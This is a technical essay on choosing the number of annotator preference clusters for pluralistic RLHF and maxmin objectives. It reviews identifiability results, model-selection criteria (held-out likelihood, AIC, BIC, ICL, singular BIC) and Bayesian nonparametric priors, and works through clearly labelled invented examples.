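Choosing the number of clusters by fit finds a true number only if people's preferences fall into discrete types, the data can reveal those types, and the best-fitting number of clusters equals the number of types. Types could exist without showing up in the data, and a clustering can fit well even when there are no types.

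### Types or a continuum

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot prompts and picked one of four responses to each. For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed along one of two value dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational, or survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Two responses leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension (scored 0 and 1), one was balanced (0.5), and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The researchers then averaged each person's scores. People in every country differed widely, but the overall distribution had a single peak near "balanced".

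Distinct types could still exist despite the single peak, because each person's scores come from only about 14 choices across both dimensions, and the resulting noise can blur separate groups together. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The survey is therefore evidence against two large, widely separated groups on these dimensions, but not against small groups, close groups, or groups that differ in some other way.

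People are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which an annotator rated two identical responses, from the same model to the same prompt, 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not distinct groups exist, so studies that cluster annotators offer less direct evidence than they seem to. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) clusters annotators of possibly sexist texts. It compares solutions with 2 to 20 clusters by silhouette score, which is highest when people are close to their own cluster and far from the next. For the 348 English annotators, three clusters scored best, at 0.43. Members of the three clusters answered "yes" 22%, 44% and 64%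 of the time, and the middle cluster was the largest, with 224 people. The results would look much the same if annotators varied along a continuum with a single peak and the algorithm cut it into three.

The silhouette score could not have favoured a continuum, because it is undefined for a single cluster. People spread evenly along a line would score about 0.63 with two clusters, though scores tend to be lower when the clustering uses several features, as it did here. For the Spanish annotators, two clusters scored 0.465 and three scored 0.349. The researchers still used three, partly because this reduced the average gap between an annotator's "yes" rate and her cluster's mean from 0.099 to 0.059. Dividing any continuum more finely would also reduce this gap.

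*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a few clusters help to predict people's ratings. A language model wrote a short description of each rater's values, based on some of that person's ratings. From 100 descriptions, an algorithm then chose the two, four or eight that best predicted all raters' answers, and the researchers tested them on new raters. In DICES, where 160 people judged the toxicity of AI conversations, two clusters kept 60% of the predictive information in raters' own examples. In the survey dataset OpinionQA, they kept 51%. Eight clusters did about as well as a separate description for every rater.

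Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in these two datasets may fall into a few "modes" of agreement, but a continuum of tastes would give similar numbers. If tastes follow a normal distribution along one dimension, cutting it in half captures 64% of the variance, the best four clusters capture 88%, and the best eight capture 97%. The comparison is rough because predictive information is not quite the same as variance. Still, the two DICES clusters are described as people with high and low tolerance for offensive language, and these sound like the two halves of one scale.

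In all four of the study's large datasets, prediction improved with each increase in the number of clusters. Clusters preserved less information in the other two, which Sorensen and colleagues take as a possible sign that the variation in those datasets is harder to categorise. One contains 864 people's judgements of hate speech. The other, ValuePrism, provides no evidence about how people group, because each of its "raters" is a value, right or duty.

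The clusters matched demographic groups in one dataset but not in another. In OpinionQA, one cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals. In DICES, the four clusters cut across every demographic group, and dividing raters into only two clusters still predicted ratings better than their country did. A developer therefore cannot assume that protecting the worst-off cluster protects a recognised minority, or that protecting demographic groups covers the main disagreements.

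*Modeling Preferences* (2023) fits a mixture model that estimates the number of preference groups from rankings and ratings. In a panel of reviewers, it found one dominant group and a single outlier, much like the type-c annotator. The researchers describe the outlier as someone who might otherwise have had undue influence on the panel's decision. A maxmin objective with two clusters could give this reviewer complete priority, so even a convincing estimate of the number of groups does not determine how much weight each should get.

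### What choices can reveal

Suppose now that types do exist. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one choice per person between two responses is not enough to reveal them in general. Let each person's reward be linear in known features, with weights $\beta$, and let $d$ be the difference between the two responses' features. If half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, the share choosing the first response is

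$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top d)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. This holds for every pair of responses and every $\beta$, including zero. Two fiercely opposed camps therefore produce the same data as a population with no preferences at all, however many people take part.

Stronger assumptions can make such data informative. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with exactly two Bradley–Terry types and at least five items, the pairwise choice probabilities almost always determine both types' rewards and their shares. Five items give ten pairwise probabilities for nine unknowns, whereas four items give only six for seven. The exceptions, which include opposite camps of equal size, have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability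 of being among them. The theorem assumes exact probabilities and a known number of types, so it can't help a developer find that number.

Asking the same person twice gives more information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code the two possible answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance between people's average answers. They show that

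$$P(\text{two people disagree})-P(\text{one person contradicts herself})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If people split into two equal camps and each person always answers the same question the same way, two random people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts herself, so $\tau=1$. If everyone answers at random, two answers to the same question differ half the time, whether they come from two people or from one person asked twice, so $\tau=0$. An even split can also come from people who have no preference but have to pick something. Letting people abstain would show how many of them there are.

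Persistent disagreement still doesn't determine the number of types. Suppose people's probabilities of choosing the first response are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With up to three answers per person to the same comparison, this population can't be distinguished from one with two equal types, who choose the first response about 21% and 79% of the time. For example, the chance that someone chooses it three times in a row is one quarter in both populations. In general, $m$ answers per person determine only the first $m$ moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (its mean, its mean square and so on), and some mixture of at most $\lfloor m/2\rfloor+1$ types always has the same moments.

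Chidambaram and colleagues recommend offering three responses instead of two. Suppose half the population gives the three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them the opposite rewards. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the choice probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. The first half chooses the responses 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the whole population chooses them 44%, 12% and 44% of the time. People without preferences would choose each a third of the time. The middle response's low share reveals the two groups, even though each person chose only once.

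The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from work in econometrics, says that such choices determine the whole distribution of $\beta$ under four conditions:

- each choice is among at least three responses;
- the responses' features vary freely in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are independent of the responses they see;
- extreme weights are rare enough for the moments of the distribution to determine it, as with a normal distribution.

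The second condition is hard to meet with language models, because their responses to one prompt are often alike. The theorem also assumes linear rewards and an unlimited number of people.

In a simulated test, Chidambaram and colleagues created three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user choose once from two or three phrases. With two phrases, the best of the fitted models predicted the opposed personalities' preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With three, the figure was 58.4% for both. Models trained on a large dataset with the true labels reached 76.0% and 77.3%. A choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the gain may not come from telling the opposites apart.

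Another solution is to collect many different comparisons from each person. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) gives a general method for proving that such data determine the types, provided that each person's answers are independent given their type. Without types, determining one person's feature weights takes at least as many varied comparisons as there are features. In practice it takes more, because the formula of Chidambaram and colleagues uses the probability of each choice, which a single answer doesn't reveal. Even PRISM's most active rater gave far fewer ratings than a small language model has features.

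The types also stay hidden if annotators never see responses that would divide them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. In 60–80% of cases, a set contained no response that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards survival values. When they asked a model to write four responses at once, with diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Annotators may therefore appear to form a single cluster only because the responses they saw were so similar.

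### How the best-fitting number grows with the data

Counting annotator types is unreliable even when the data are rich enough to reveal any that exist. A Bayesian mixture model can treat the number of types as unknown, giving each possible number a prior probability and using the data to update it to a posterior probability. If the model's assumptions about each type are exactly right, the posterior concentrates on the true number as data accumulate.

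Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, prove that this fails if the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong. Suppose that no finite mixture of the assumed form produced the observations $X_1,\dots,X_N$, though such mixtures can come as close as one likes. Then, under some regularity conditions, for every fixed number $k$,

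$$P(K=k\mid X_1,\dots,X_N)\to 0 \quad\text{as } N\to\infty.$$

The proof uses the fact that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on mixtures closer and closer to the true distribution. Mixtures with at most $k$ components cannot come arbitrarily close to that distribution, because a limit of such mixtures would itself have at most $k$ components. The posterior probability of at most $k$ components therefore goes to zero.

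Cai and colleagues illustrate this by fitting mixtures of normal distributions to samples of 50 to 10,000 points. The posterior settled on two components when the data came from two normal distributions, but when the data came from two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails, the number of components kept rising with the sample size. It also rose when only 1% of otherwise normal data came from a Laplace distribution. Capping the number of components doesn't help, since the posterior then typically concentrates on the cap.

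For annotators, the form of the components is wrong if members of a type have slightly different rewards, or if tastes form a continuum. But some of the theorem's conditions need checking before it applies to choice data:

- Similar parameters must give similar data. Logistic choice probabilities satisfy this.
- Mixtures of the assumed form must be able to approximate people's real behaviour as closely as one likes. This is plausible if each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, but may fail if her answers also depend on fatigue or on the order of the prompts.
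- Different mixtures must produce different data. This fails with one two-way choice per person.
- Parameters that grow without limit must produce distributions that spread out indefinitely or collapse onto a set with no probability under the model. In a logistic model, larger and larger rewards only push choice probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the condition fails unless the developer bounds the rewards.
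- No finite mixture of the assumed form may match the true distribution exactly. If everyone answers the same $m$ comparisons once, only $2^m$ different sets of answers are possible, and at most $2^m$ types can reproduce any continuum exactly. The number of types then stops growing eventually, though with 20 comparisons this limit is over a million. If the prompts keep changing, there may be no limit.

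The theorem does not show how fast the number grows. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, simulated 10,000 points from four clusters and fitted a model that could not represent the tilted shape of one of them. Summaries of the fitted clusterings mostly contained seven clusters. In the example they examined, four components between them covered the tilted cluster. They call such overestimation considerable but find that the results are often still interpretable. An analyst could recognise the four pieces as one group, but a maxmin objective would treat each piece as a separate group.

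Choice data can show the same growth. Suppose each annotator chooses ten times between a concise and a detailed response, and annotators' probabilities of choosing the concise one are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no types. A developer fits mixtures in which each type has its own probability, and chooses $K$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The table shows roughly what she would find.

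| Annotators | Best-fitting number of types | Share of people in each end type |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 3 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 12% |

A fourth type improves the log-likelihood by about 0.011 per annotator. With 100 annotators the total gain is about 1, less than the penalty of 4.6. With 1,000 annotators the gain is about 11 and the penalty is 6.9, so the developer adds the fourth type. The number of types would stop growing at six, because six types can reproduce the distribution of ten answers exactly.

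Suppose the developer uses the best-fitting $K$ in a maxmin objective. One policy gives rewards that fall steadily from 0.9 at one end of the continuum to 0.1 at the other, and a rival policy gives everyone 0.25. If we treat the first policy's worst-off cluster as a slice at the low end of the continuum, its mean reward is 0.30 with ten annotators, 0.22 with 100 and 0.17 with 1,000. The developer therefore picks the first policy with ten annotators and the rival with 100 or more. Switching to the rival halves the average reward from 0.5 to 0.25. The objective becomes more protective only because the developer collected more data, since people's tastes are the same in both cases and nobody has argued for protecting a smaller fraction of them.

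### Types as an approximation

Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems. They add that types are easier to interpret and to identify from limited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* likewise groups people into types, arguing that learning a separate reward function for every individual is impractical with finite data.

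This is a good reason to use types for prediction. In the example of the ten choices, three types describe the continuum well and four describe it almost perfectly, so a developer who only wants to predict choices loses little by picking either number. The same argument also supports averaging the clusters' rewards in proportion to their size, since splitting well-fitted clusters further barely changes that average.

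The defence is much weaker for maxmin. Three types and four are both good approximations, but maxmin protects the average member of the worst-off 29% with three types and of the worst-off 18% with four. Predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer either fraction. The approximation also creates sharp boundaries between similar people. With two clusters, an annotator who chooses the concise response 49% of the time and one who chooses it 51% of the time belong to different clusters. If one of those clusters is the worst off, the objective gives extra weight only to the annotator in it.

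A developer can test whether her clusters are real groups or just convenient divisions by refitting the mixture to increasingly large random subsets of annotators. If the best-fitting number of clusters stays at three from 200 annotators to 20,000, and few people fall between clusters, she has some reason to treat them as real groups. If the number keeps rising, it partly depends on her annotation budget, and she needs some other reason to protect a fraction of annotators that size.

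## Choosing the cluster count by statistical fit

Even if types are only convenient divisions of a continuum, a developer has to set $K$, and usually picks the value that best fits the annotators' choices. Fit to the training data is not enough to choose $K$, because a model with more clusters can always match those data at least as well. Statisticians instead test each $K$ on held-out choices, penalize extra parameters, or give $K$ a prior distribution.

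### Held-out likelihood

Smyth (1998), in *Model selection for probabilistic clustering using cross-validated likelihood*, developed the first approach for mixture models. Applied to annotators, it works like this:

1. Split the annotators at random into two halves.
2. Fit mixtures with $K=1,2,3,\dots$ to one half, restarting EM from several guesses and keeping the best result for each $K$.
3. Compute how probable each fitted mixture makes the choices of the other half.
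4. Repeat with 20 to 50 random splits, average the results, and pick the $K$ with the highest average.

If $S_m$ is the set of annotators held out in split $m$, and the hats mark quantities fitted to everyone else, the score is

$$\mathrm{CV}(K)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{i\in S_m}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat w_k^{(m)}\,\hat L_{ik}^{(m)}.$$

The expected score per annotator equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fitted model from the true distribution of choices. The $K$ with the highest expected score is therefore the one whose fitted model is closest to that distribution, even if no mixture matches it exactly. Because the models are fitted to only half the data, the score tends to favour somewhat fewer clusters than the full data could support.

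Smyth applied the method to a long-standing disagreement among atmospheric scientists about how many recurring pressure patterns the northern winter has. Smyth took daily maps from 44 winters, summarised each map by two numbers, and held out whole winters, half of them at a time. Three clusters scored best on the held-out winters, whereas the Bayesian information criterion favoured one. When Smyth described each map with about six numbers or more, the held-out score also favoured one cluster. However, three clusters fitted to these more detailed maps had almost the same centres as before, with correlations above 0.92, so the patterns were still present. The model had more parameters to estimate from the same 44 winters, and the estimates became too poor to help prediction. A developer who describes responses with more features can miss clusters for the same reason.

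Held-out likelihood may also perform worse than other criteria. *Generalized Model Selection for Unsupervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Vaithyanathan and Dom, 1999) compared it with a Bayesian score in experiments where the right answer was known, and the Bayesian score gave better results.

### New choices or new people

A developer can hold out comparisons in two ways. Smyth's procedure, as described above, holds out whole annotators. Alternatively, she can hold out a few comparisons from every annotator, use the rest to compute each person's posterior weights $\hat\gamma_{ik}$, and score the predictions

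$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_{ik}\;\sigma\big(\hat R_k(x,y^{+})-\hat R_k(x,y^{-})\big).$$

This second test measures how well the clusters predict further choices by the same people. If everyone has made enough comparisons, it may favour giving each person their own cluster, even if no two people have similar preferences. Holding out whole annotators tests whether the same types recur in people whose data wasn't used to fit the model, which matters more if the policy is for a wider population of users.

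In the running example, one annotator in ten is of type c, and the choice of what to hold out can change which policy the developer picks. Suppose the developer holds out whole annotators. If the type-c annotator is in the half used for fitting, nobody in the other half shares her type. If she is in the held-out half, the model is fitted without any data on her type. Adding a cluster for her therefore can't improve the held-out score under any split, however many comparisons she has made, so the developer will stop at two clusters and pick policy B. If the developer holds out single comparisons instead, a third cluster can improve the score, and the developer then picks policy C.

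For a new annotator, the model also has to infer her type from her choices. The probability of all her choices is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose two equally common types disagree on every comparison, and each person makes her type's choice 80% of the time. A two-cluster model gives her first choice a probability of 50%, the same as a single cluster does, so it gains nothing if each person makes only one comparison. If her first choice was typical of type 1, the model gives a second such choice a probability of $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$. Over 20 comparisons, knowing her type in advance would raise the log-likelihood by about 3.9 nats (units of natural logarithm). Having to infer it from her choices reduces this gain by $\ln 2\approx0.7$, to 3.2 nats.

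### What an average hides

Both versions sum the log-likelihood over all annotators, so a small group has little effect on the score. Suppose a group supplies 3% of the labels, and giving it its own model would raise the log-likelihood of its choices by 0.2 nats per comparison. This is a large improvement, about the same as raising the probability of a correct prediction from 55% to 67%, but it raises the average over all comparisons by only $0.03\times0.2=0.006$ nats.

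Now suppose the developer instead uses the extra cluster to split a majority that supplies 70% of the labels, and this improves predictions for the majority by only 0.01 nats. The average over all labels rises by 0.007 nats, so the model that splits the majority scores higher. The maxmin objective then protects two groups that hardly disagree, while the small group remains in a cluster whose mean doesn't reflect its preferences.

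Rare types improve the measured fit even less when the developer holds out whole annotators. If a model assigns a type 3% of the population, it takes strong evidence to place a new person in that type. The low starting probability can cancel up to $-\ln0.03\approx3.5$ of the $20\times0.2=4$ nats that her type would gain over 20 comparisons. In a simple case, where the majority chooses the first response 34.5% of the time and the small group 65.5%, the average gain per comparison falls from about 0.006 to 0.0015 nats.

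The average also gives more weight to annotators who labelled more. The PRISM raters described earlier gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, so averaging over ratings gives the busiest rater 24 times the weight of the least busy. A developer can average over annotators instead, but a type with few members still gets little weight.

This is an odd foundation for an egalitarian method, because the maxmin objective ignores cluster size, but the score used to determine which groups become clusters gives larger groups more weight. In the example, the score favored a trivial distinction within the majority over a large one affecting the minority, and it would do so even with unlimited data. Given the errors described earlier, leaving out groups too small to estimate well is a serious defense of the score, but it doesn't cover this case.

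### Information criteria

Information criteria avoid holding out data. They use the log-likelihood $\hat\ell_K$ of the whole training set, with shares and reward functions fitted to it, and add a charge for the number of free parameters $\nu_K$. The best $K$ has the lowest score. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, review the main ones:

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\hat\ell_K+2\nu_K,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\hat\ell_K+\nu_K\ln n,$$

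$$\mathrm{ICL}=\mathrm{BIC}+2E_K,\qquad E_K=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_{ik}\ln\hat\gamma_{ik}.$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the model would predict new data, much as held-out likelihood does. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the parameters. The integrated classification likelihood (ICL) is used to find distinct groups. It adds an entropy penalty to BIC, which is zero if every annotator clearly belongs to one cluster and grows as more annotators fall between clusters.

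A larger version of the running example shows how much the choice matters. It has 200 annotators (120 of type a, 60 of type b and 20 of type c), who each make 20 comparisons. Each cluster's reward function has ten parameters, and the cluster shares add $K-1$ more in total, so $\nu_K=11K-1$. The log-likelihoods are invented.

| $K$ | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC, $n=200$ annotators | BIC, $n=4{,}000$ comparisons |
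|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2,600 | 5,220 | 5,253 | 5,283 |
| 2 | 21 | −2,450 | 4,942 | 5,011 | **5,074** |
| 3 | 32 | −2,410 | 4,884 | **4,990** | 5,085 |
| 4 | 43 | −2,395 | **4,876** | 5,018 | 5,147 |

AIC favours four clusters. BIC favours three if the developer takes $n$ to be the number of annotators and two if she takes it to be the number of comparisons. If the two-cluster solution again joins types b and c, she picks policy B when she counts comparisons and policy C when she counts annotators. Her choice of $n$ therefore determines whether 20 people get a reward of 0.2 or 0.5. AIC also leads to policy C if the fourth cluster only splits one of the three types.

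The theory behind BIC does not determine whether the sample size should be the number of annotators or the number of comparisons. Since $\ln4{,}000=\ln200+\ln20$, the two penalties differ by $\nu_K\ln20$. If the developer hires more annotators who also make 20 comparisons each, this difference stays the same while the other terms grow, and BIC's approximation ignores terms that stay bounded. In a sample of this size, however, counting comparisons instead of annotators adds 33 points to the penalty for each new cluster. A more careful penalty could use the number of annotators for the shares and the number of comparisons made by each cluster's members for that cluster's reward parameters. The score is then about 5,057 for two clusters and 5,039 for three.

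With $n=200$, BIC favours three clusters over two by 21.7 points, but ICL could reverse that preference. ICL adds a penalty of $2\ln2\approx1.4$ points for each annotator who is equally likely to belong to either of two clusters, so it would favour two clusters if adding the third left 16 more people in that position. Annotators with few comparisons are hard to assign to a cluster, so a developer who collects fewer comparisons from each person will tend to find fewer clusters with ICL, even if the annotators' preferences are just as distinct.

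BIC can also remove a minority's cluster when annotators of other types join. The third cluster improves the log-likelihood by 40, and BIC with $n=200$ requires an improvement of $\tfrac{11}{2}\ln200\approx29$. If the developer hires 1,300 more annotators, all of types a and b, the required improvement rises to 40.2. BIC then favours two clusters even if the third still improves the log-likelihood by 40, and the actual improvement would be smaller because type c is now rarer. The type-c annotators lose their cluster although their number, their preferences and their number of comparisons are unchanged. AIC's requirement stays at 11.

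These formulas assume the mixture likelihood $\sum_i\ln\sum_k w_kL_{ik}$. Methods with hard assignment, such as MaxMin-RLHF, instead compute $\sum_i\max_k\ln L_{ik}$, which is never lower for the same reward functions. Using this value in AIC can produce spurious clusters. For example, if an annotator clicks at random, a reward function with ten parameters can fit all 20 of her choices perfectly about half the time, which improves the log-likelihood by $20\ln2\approx13.9$. This exceeds the improvement of 11 that AIC requires, so she gets her own cluster. Under the mixture likelihood, the cluster's share of only $1/200$ reduces the improvement by $\ln200\approx5.3$, to about 8.6, which is too small to justify adding the cluster.

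### Why mixtures strain the theory

The usual justification for these criteria assumes that different parameter values give different distributions of choices. Mixtures violate this assumption when the model has more clusters than there are types. Suppose there are two types and the developer fits three clusters. The distribution of choices is the same if the third cluster has a share of zero and any reward function, or if it duplicates one of the others and the two divide their joint share in any proportion. Celeux and colleagues therefore call the number of components a "poorly defined quantity".

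Statisticians call such models singular because their Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data determine the parameters, has no inverse. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) show that BIC can penalize an unnecessary component too heavily. They fitted a mixture of two normal distributions with three free parameters to simulated data. When the data came from two distributions, twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the true model's, fell by 2.98 for each unit of $\ln n$, close to BIC's penalty of 3. When the data came from a single distribution, it fell by only 1.62, close to the theoretical value of 1.5. These figures are for the whole model, and a single distribution with an unknown mean already has a penalty of 1. BIC's penalty for the unnecessary component is therefore 2, four times the theoretical 0.5.

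The correct charge depends on the true number of clusters, which is what the developer wants to find. Drton and Plummer get around this by computing a score for each possible true number up to $K$ and averaging the results, with more weight on numbers that the data support. The log marginal likelihood of a model with $K$ clusters, when the truth has $j$, is roughly $\hat\ell_K-\lambda_{Kj}\ln n$. For ten reward parameters per cluster, one of their bounds is

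$$\lambda_{Kj}\le\tfrac12\big[\,11j-1+5(K-j)\,\big],$$

so an unnecessary cluster costs $\tfrac52\ln n$ instead of BIC's $\tfrac{11}{2}\ln n$. If we use this bound in the invented case and count comparisons, their singular BIC favours three clusters, where the ordinary version favoured two. If we count annotators, three and four are almost level.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, agree that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity here, but note that the method can be used only where the coefficients $\lambda_{Kj}$ are known in advance. For a large neural reward model, a developer would have at best a loose bound on these coefficients.

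Celeux and colleagues cite a proof by Christine Keribin that the ordinary BIC does find the true number of components, given enough data, if the components' probability densities are bounded. Choice probabilities never exceed one, so they meet that condition. But the proof assumes that the model is right. If it isn't, BIC tends to keep adding components as data accumulate, like the posterior in the previous section. Celeux and colleagues report that with real data BIC often chooses the largest number considered.

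Computing $\hat\ell_K$ is also difficult because EM finds a local optimum, while the criteria require the global one. If the run with three clusters had stopped at −2,421 instead of −2,410, BIC with $n=200$ would have selected two clusters. Restarting EM helps, but Drton and Plummer restarted it 5,000 times for each model of a small astronomical dataset, and that many restarts would take too much compute with a language model.

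Counting parameters also greatly overstates the complexity of a neural network, because regularisation and early stopping prevent the network from using most of the freedom its parameters give it. In the invented case, the second cluster improves the log-likelihood by 150. If the reward model were instead a single layer on the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, a second cluster would add 769 parameters, and AIC would require an improvement of more than 769. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it would require more than 4,097, but even a model that predicted every choice perfectly could gain only 2,600. The developer would always end up with one cluster, and so with policy A.

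Celeux and colleagues describe the slope heuristic, which estimates the penalty for each added cluster from the data. Once there are more clusters than the data need, each new one improves the log-likelihood by a roughly constant amount, and the method sets the penalty at twice that amount. If the fourth cluster's improvement of 15 is typical of unnecessary clusters, the penalty is 30, so the method keeps the second and third clusters, with improvements of 150 and 40, and rejects the fourth. The nominal number of parameters per cluster doesn't affect the choice, as long as every cluster adds the same number. But the developer has to fit several more clusters than she expects to need, to check that the improvements level off.

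### What simulations found

Of the well-studied models, latent class models are the most similar to the annotator mixture. They describe people's answers to a fixed list of questions and assume that the answers are independent once we know a person's class. In *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis*, Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén (2007) simulated these and two related kinds of model with 200, 500 and 1,000 people. Among the information criteria, BIC was best at finding the true number of classes.

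The bootstrap likelihood ratio test was a very consistent indicator across all three kinds of model. To apply it to the invented case, a developer would generate many artificial datasets from the fitted three-cluster model, fit both three and four clusters to each, and count how often the unneeded fourth cluster improves the log-likelihood by 15 or more. The test doesn't rely on the theory that fails for singular models, but it requires fitting two models to every artificial dataset.

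Drton and Plummer used some of the same simulated settings, and their results show how much the size of the smallest class matters. In the table, people answer eight yes-or-no questions and belong to one of four classes, which are either equal in size or have shares of 71%, 14%, 10% and 5%. Each number is how many of 100 samples led to the correct answer of four classes. The singular BIC is a version of the BIC with a moderately light penalty for unnecessary classes.

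| People | BIC, equal classes | BIC, unequal classes | Singular BIC, equal | Singular BIC, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 0 | 96 | 32 |
| 200 | 98 | 4 | 96 | 53 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | 97 | 98 |

With 200 people, BIC almost always finds the correct number of classes if they are equal in size, but almost never if they are unequal. In the unequal case, it found two classes in 46 samples and three in 50, instead of four. The smallest class has about ten members in a sample of this size, and presumably it was usually among those merged into a larger one. BIC needed 1,000 people, about 48 of them in the smallest class, to find all four classes in 98 samples. So a general finding that BIC "recovers $K$" gives little assurance to someone who wants to protect a group of 5%.

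The singular version does much better, but its result depends on what the developer assumes about class sizes. When Drton and Plummer used a uniform prior for those sizes, it almost always chose six classes, the most they allowed.

AIC, by contrast, tends to find too many components. Celeux and colleagues mention a variant, AIC3, that penalizes each parameter by three points instead of two and has worked well for latent class models, though the reasons are largely unknown. In the invented case, AIC3 is 4,916 for three clusters and 4,919 for four, so it favours three.

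All these studies score a criterion by how often it finds the exact number of classes. For maxmin, finding too few classes can be worse than finding too many. Splitting a class into two identical halves leaves the objective unchanged, apart from noise, whereas merging a small class with a large one can hide the worst-off people altogether. A developer who worries most about merging has some reason to prefer a criterion that errs towards more clusters, though the estimates will then be noisier.

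### Priors on the number of clusters

In the Bayesian mixtures described earlier, the posterior probability of each $K$ is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, so the prior can easily determine the result. Celeux and colleagues fitted mixtures to a standard dataset of enzyme measurements and got nearly equal log marginal likelihoods for three components (−74.2) and four (−74.3). With a common prior that favours fewer components, the posterior odds were about 4.5 to 1 for three.

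The prior on the shares also matters. When Celeux and colleagues fitted four components to the same data, a prior that favours similar shares split the largest component into two overlapping ones. A prior that tolerates very small shares left the largest component whole and added a tiny one with 1.2% of the data. The overall fit was nearly the same. With annotators, the first result would divide the majority, while the second would give a minority of 1.2% its own cluster, even though $K$ is 4 in both.

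The Dirichlet process is a popular prior that sets no limit on the number of clusters. Imagine annotators arriving one at a time. The $i$-th joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+i-1)$, where the concentration parameter $\alpha$ is up to the analyst. The expected number of clusters, before anyone looks at the data, is

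$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i-1},$$

which grows like $\alpha\ln n$. With $\alpha=1$ it is 2.9 for ten annotators, 5.9 for 200 and 12.1 for 100,000.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) compares the Dirichlet process with an ordinary prior on a finite $K$. Under the ordinary prior, clusters tend to be roughly similar in size, whereas the Dirichlet process favors a few large clusters and many very small ones. In a test on data from three normal distributions, the Dirichlet process added tiny extra clusters and the ordinary prior did not. In general, the Dirichlet process does not converge to the true number of components even when the model of each component is exactly right, although later work has achieved convergence in some cases by giving $\alpha$ its own prior.

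Tiny extra clusters do little harm in most applications, since nearly every annotator is still in the right cluster. Chaumeny and colleagues note that these extra clusters barely affect popular measures of clustering accuracy. A maxmin objective is much more sensitive to them, because any one of these clusters could have the lowest estimated reward.

The analyst must also turn the output into a single clustering, because a fitted Bayesian mixture consists of thousands of sampled clusterings, which may have different numbers of clusters. Chaumeny and colleagues tried several standard ways of summarising them on data from the same four simulated clusters as before. For one Dirichlet process model, one method produced 161 clusters, while another produced the correct four in all 50 datasets. A developer who used the first method would run maxmin over 161 groups instead of four, with the same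 data and model.

Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, apply the Dirichlet process to preferences. Their Mallows model assumes that each cluster has a consensus ranking $\rho$ of the items, and that a person's own ranking $r$ becomes less likely the further it is from the consensus:

$$P(r)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{a}{N}\,d(r,\rho)\Big),$$

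where $N$ is the number of items, $d$ a distance between rankings, and $a$ measures how closely the cluster's members agree. If the data are only pairwise comparisons, the algorithm fills in full rankings consistent with them. It then goes round the annotators repeatedly, and each can join another cluster or start a new one.

Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people ranking 30 items, in three clusters of 50, 25 and 25. They made 30 datasets that kept only each person's top items, about eight on average, and 30 that kept about 30 pairwise comparisons per person. Their method found three clusters in 93% of the top-item datasets and 87% of the pairwise datasets. The usual alternative is to fit several finite mixtures, plot how far people are from their cluster's consensus, and look for an "elbow" where adding clusters stops helping much. This found three clusters in 57% of the top-item datasets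 and 33% of the pairwise datasets, and about a quarter of the 60 datasets had no clear elbow. When the new method found the right number, it assigned people to clusters about as accurately as a finite mixture fitted with three clusters.

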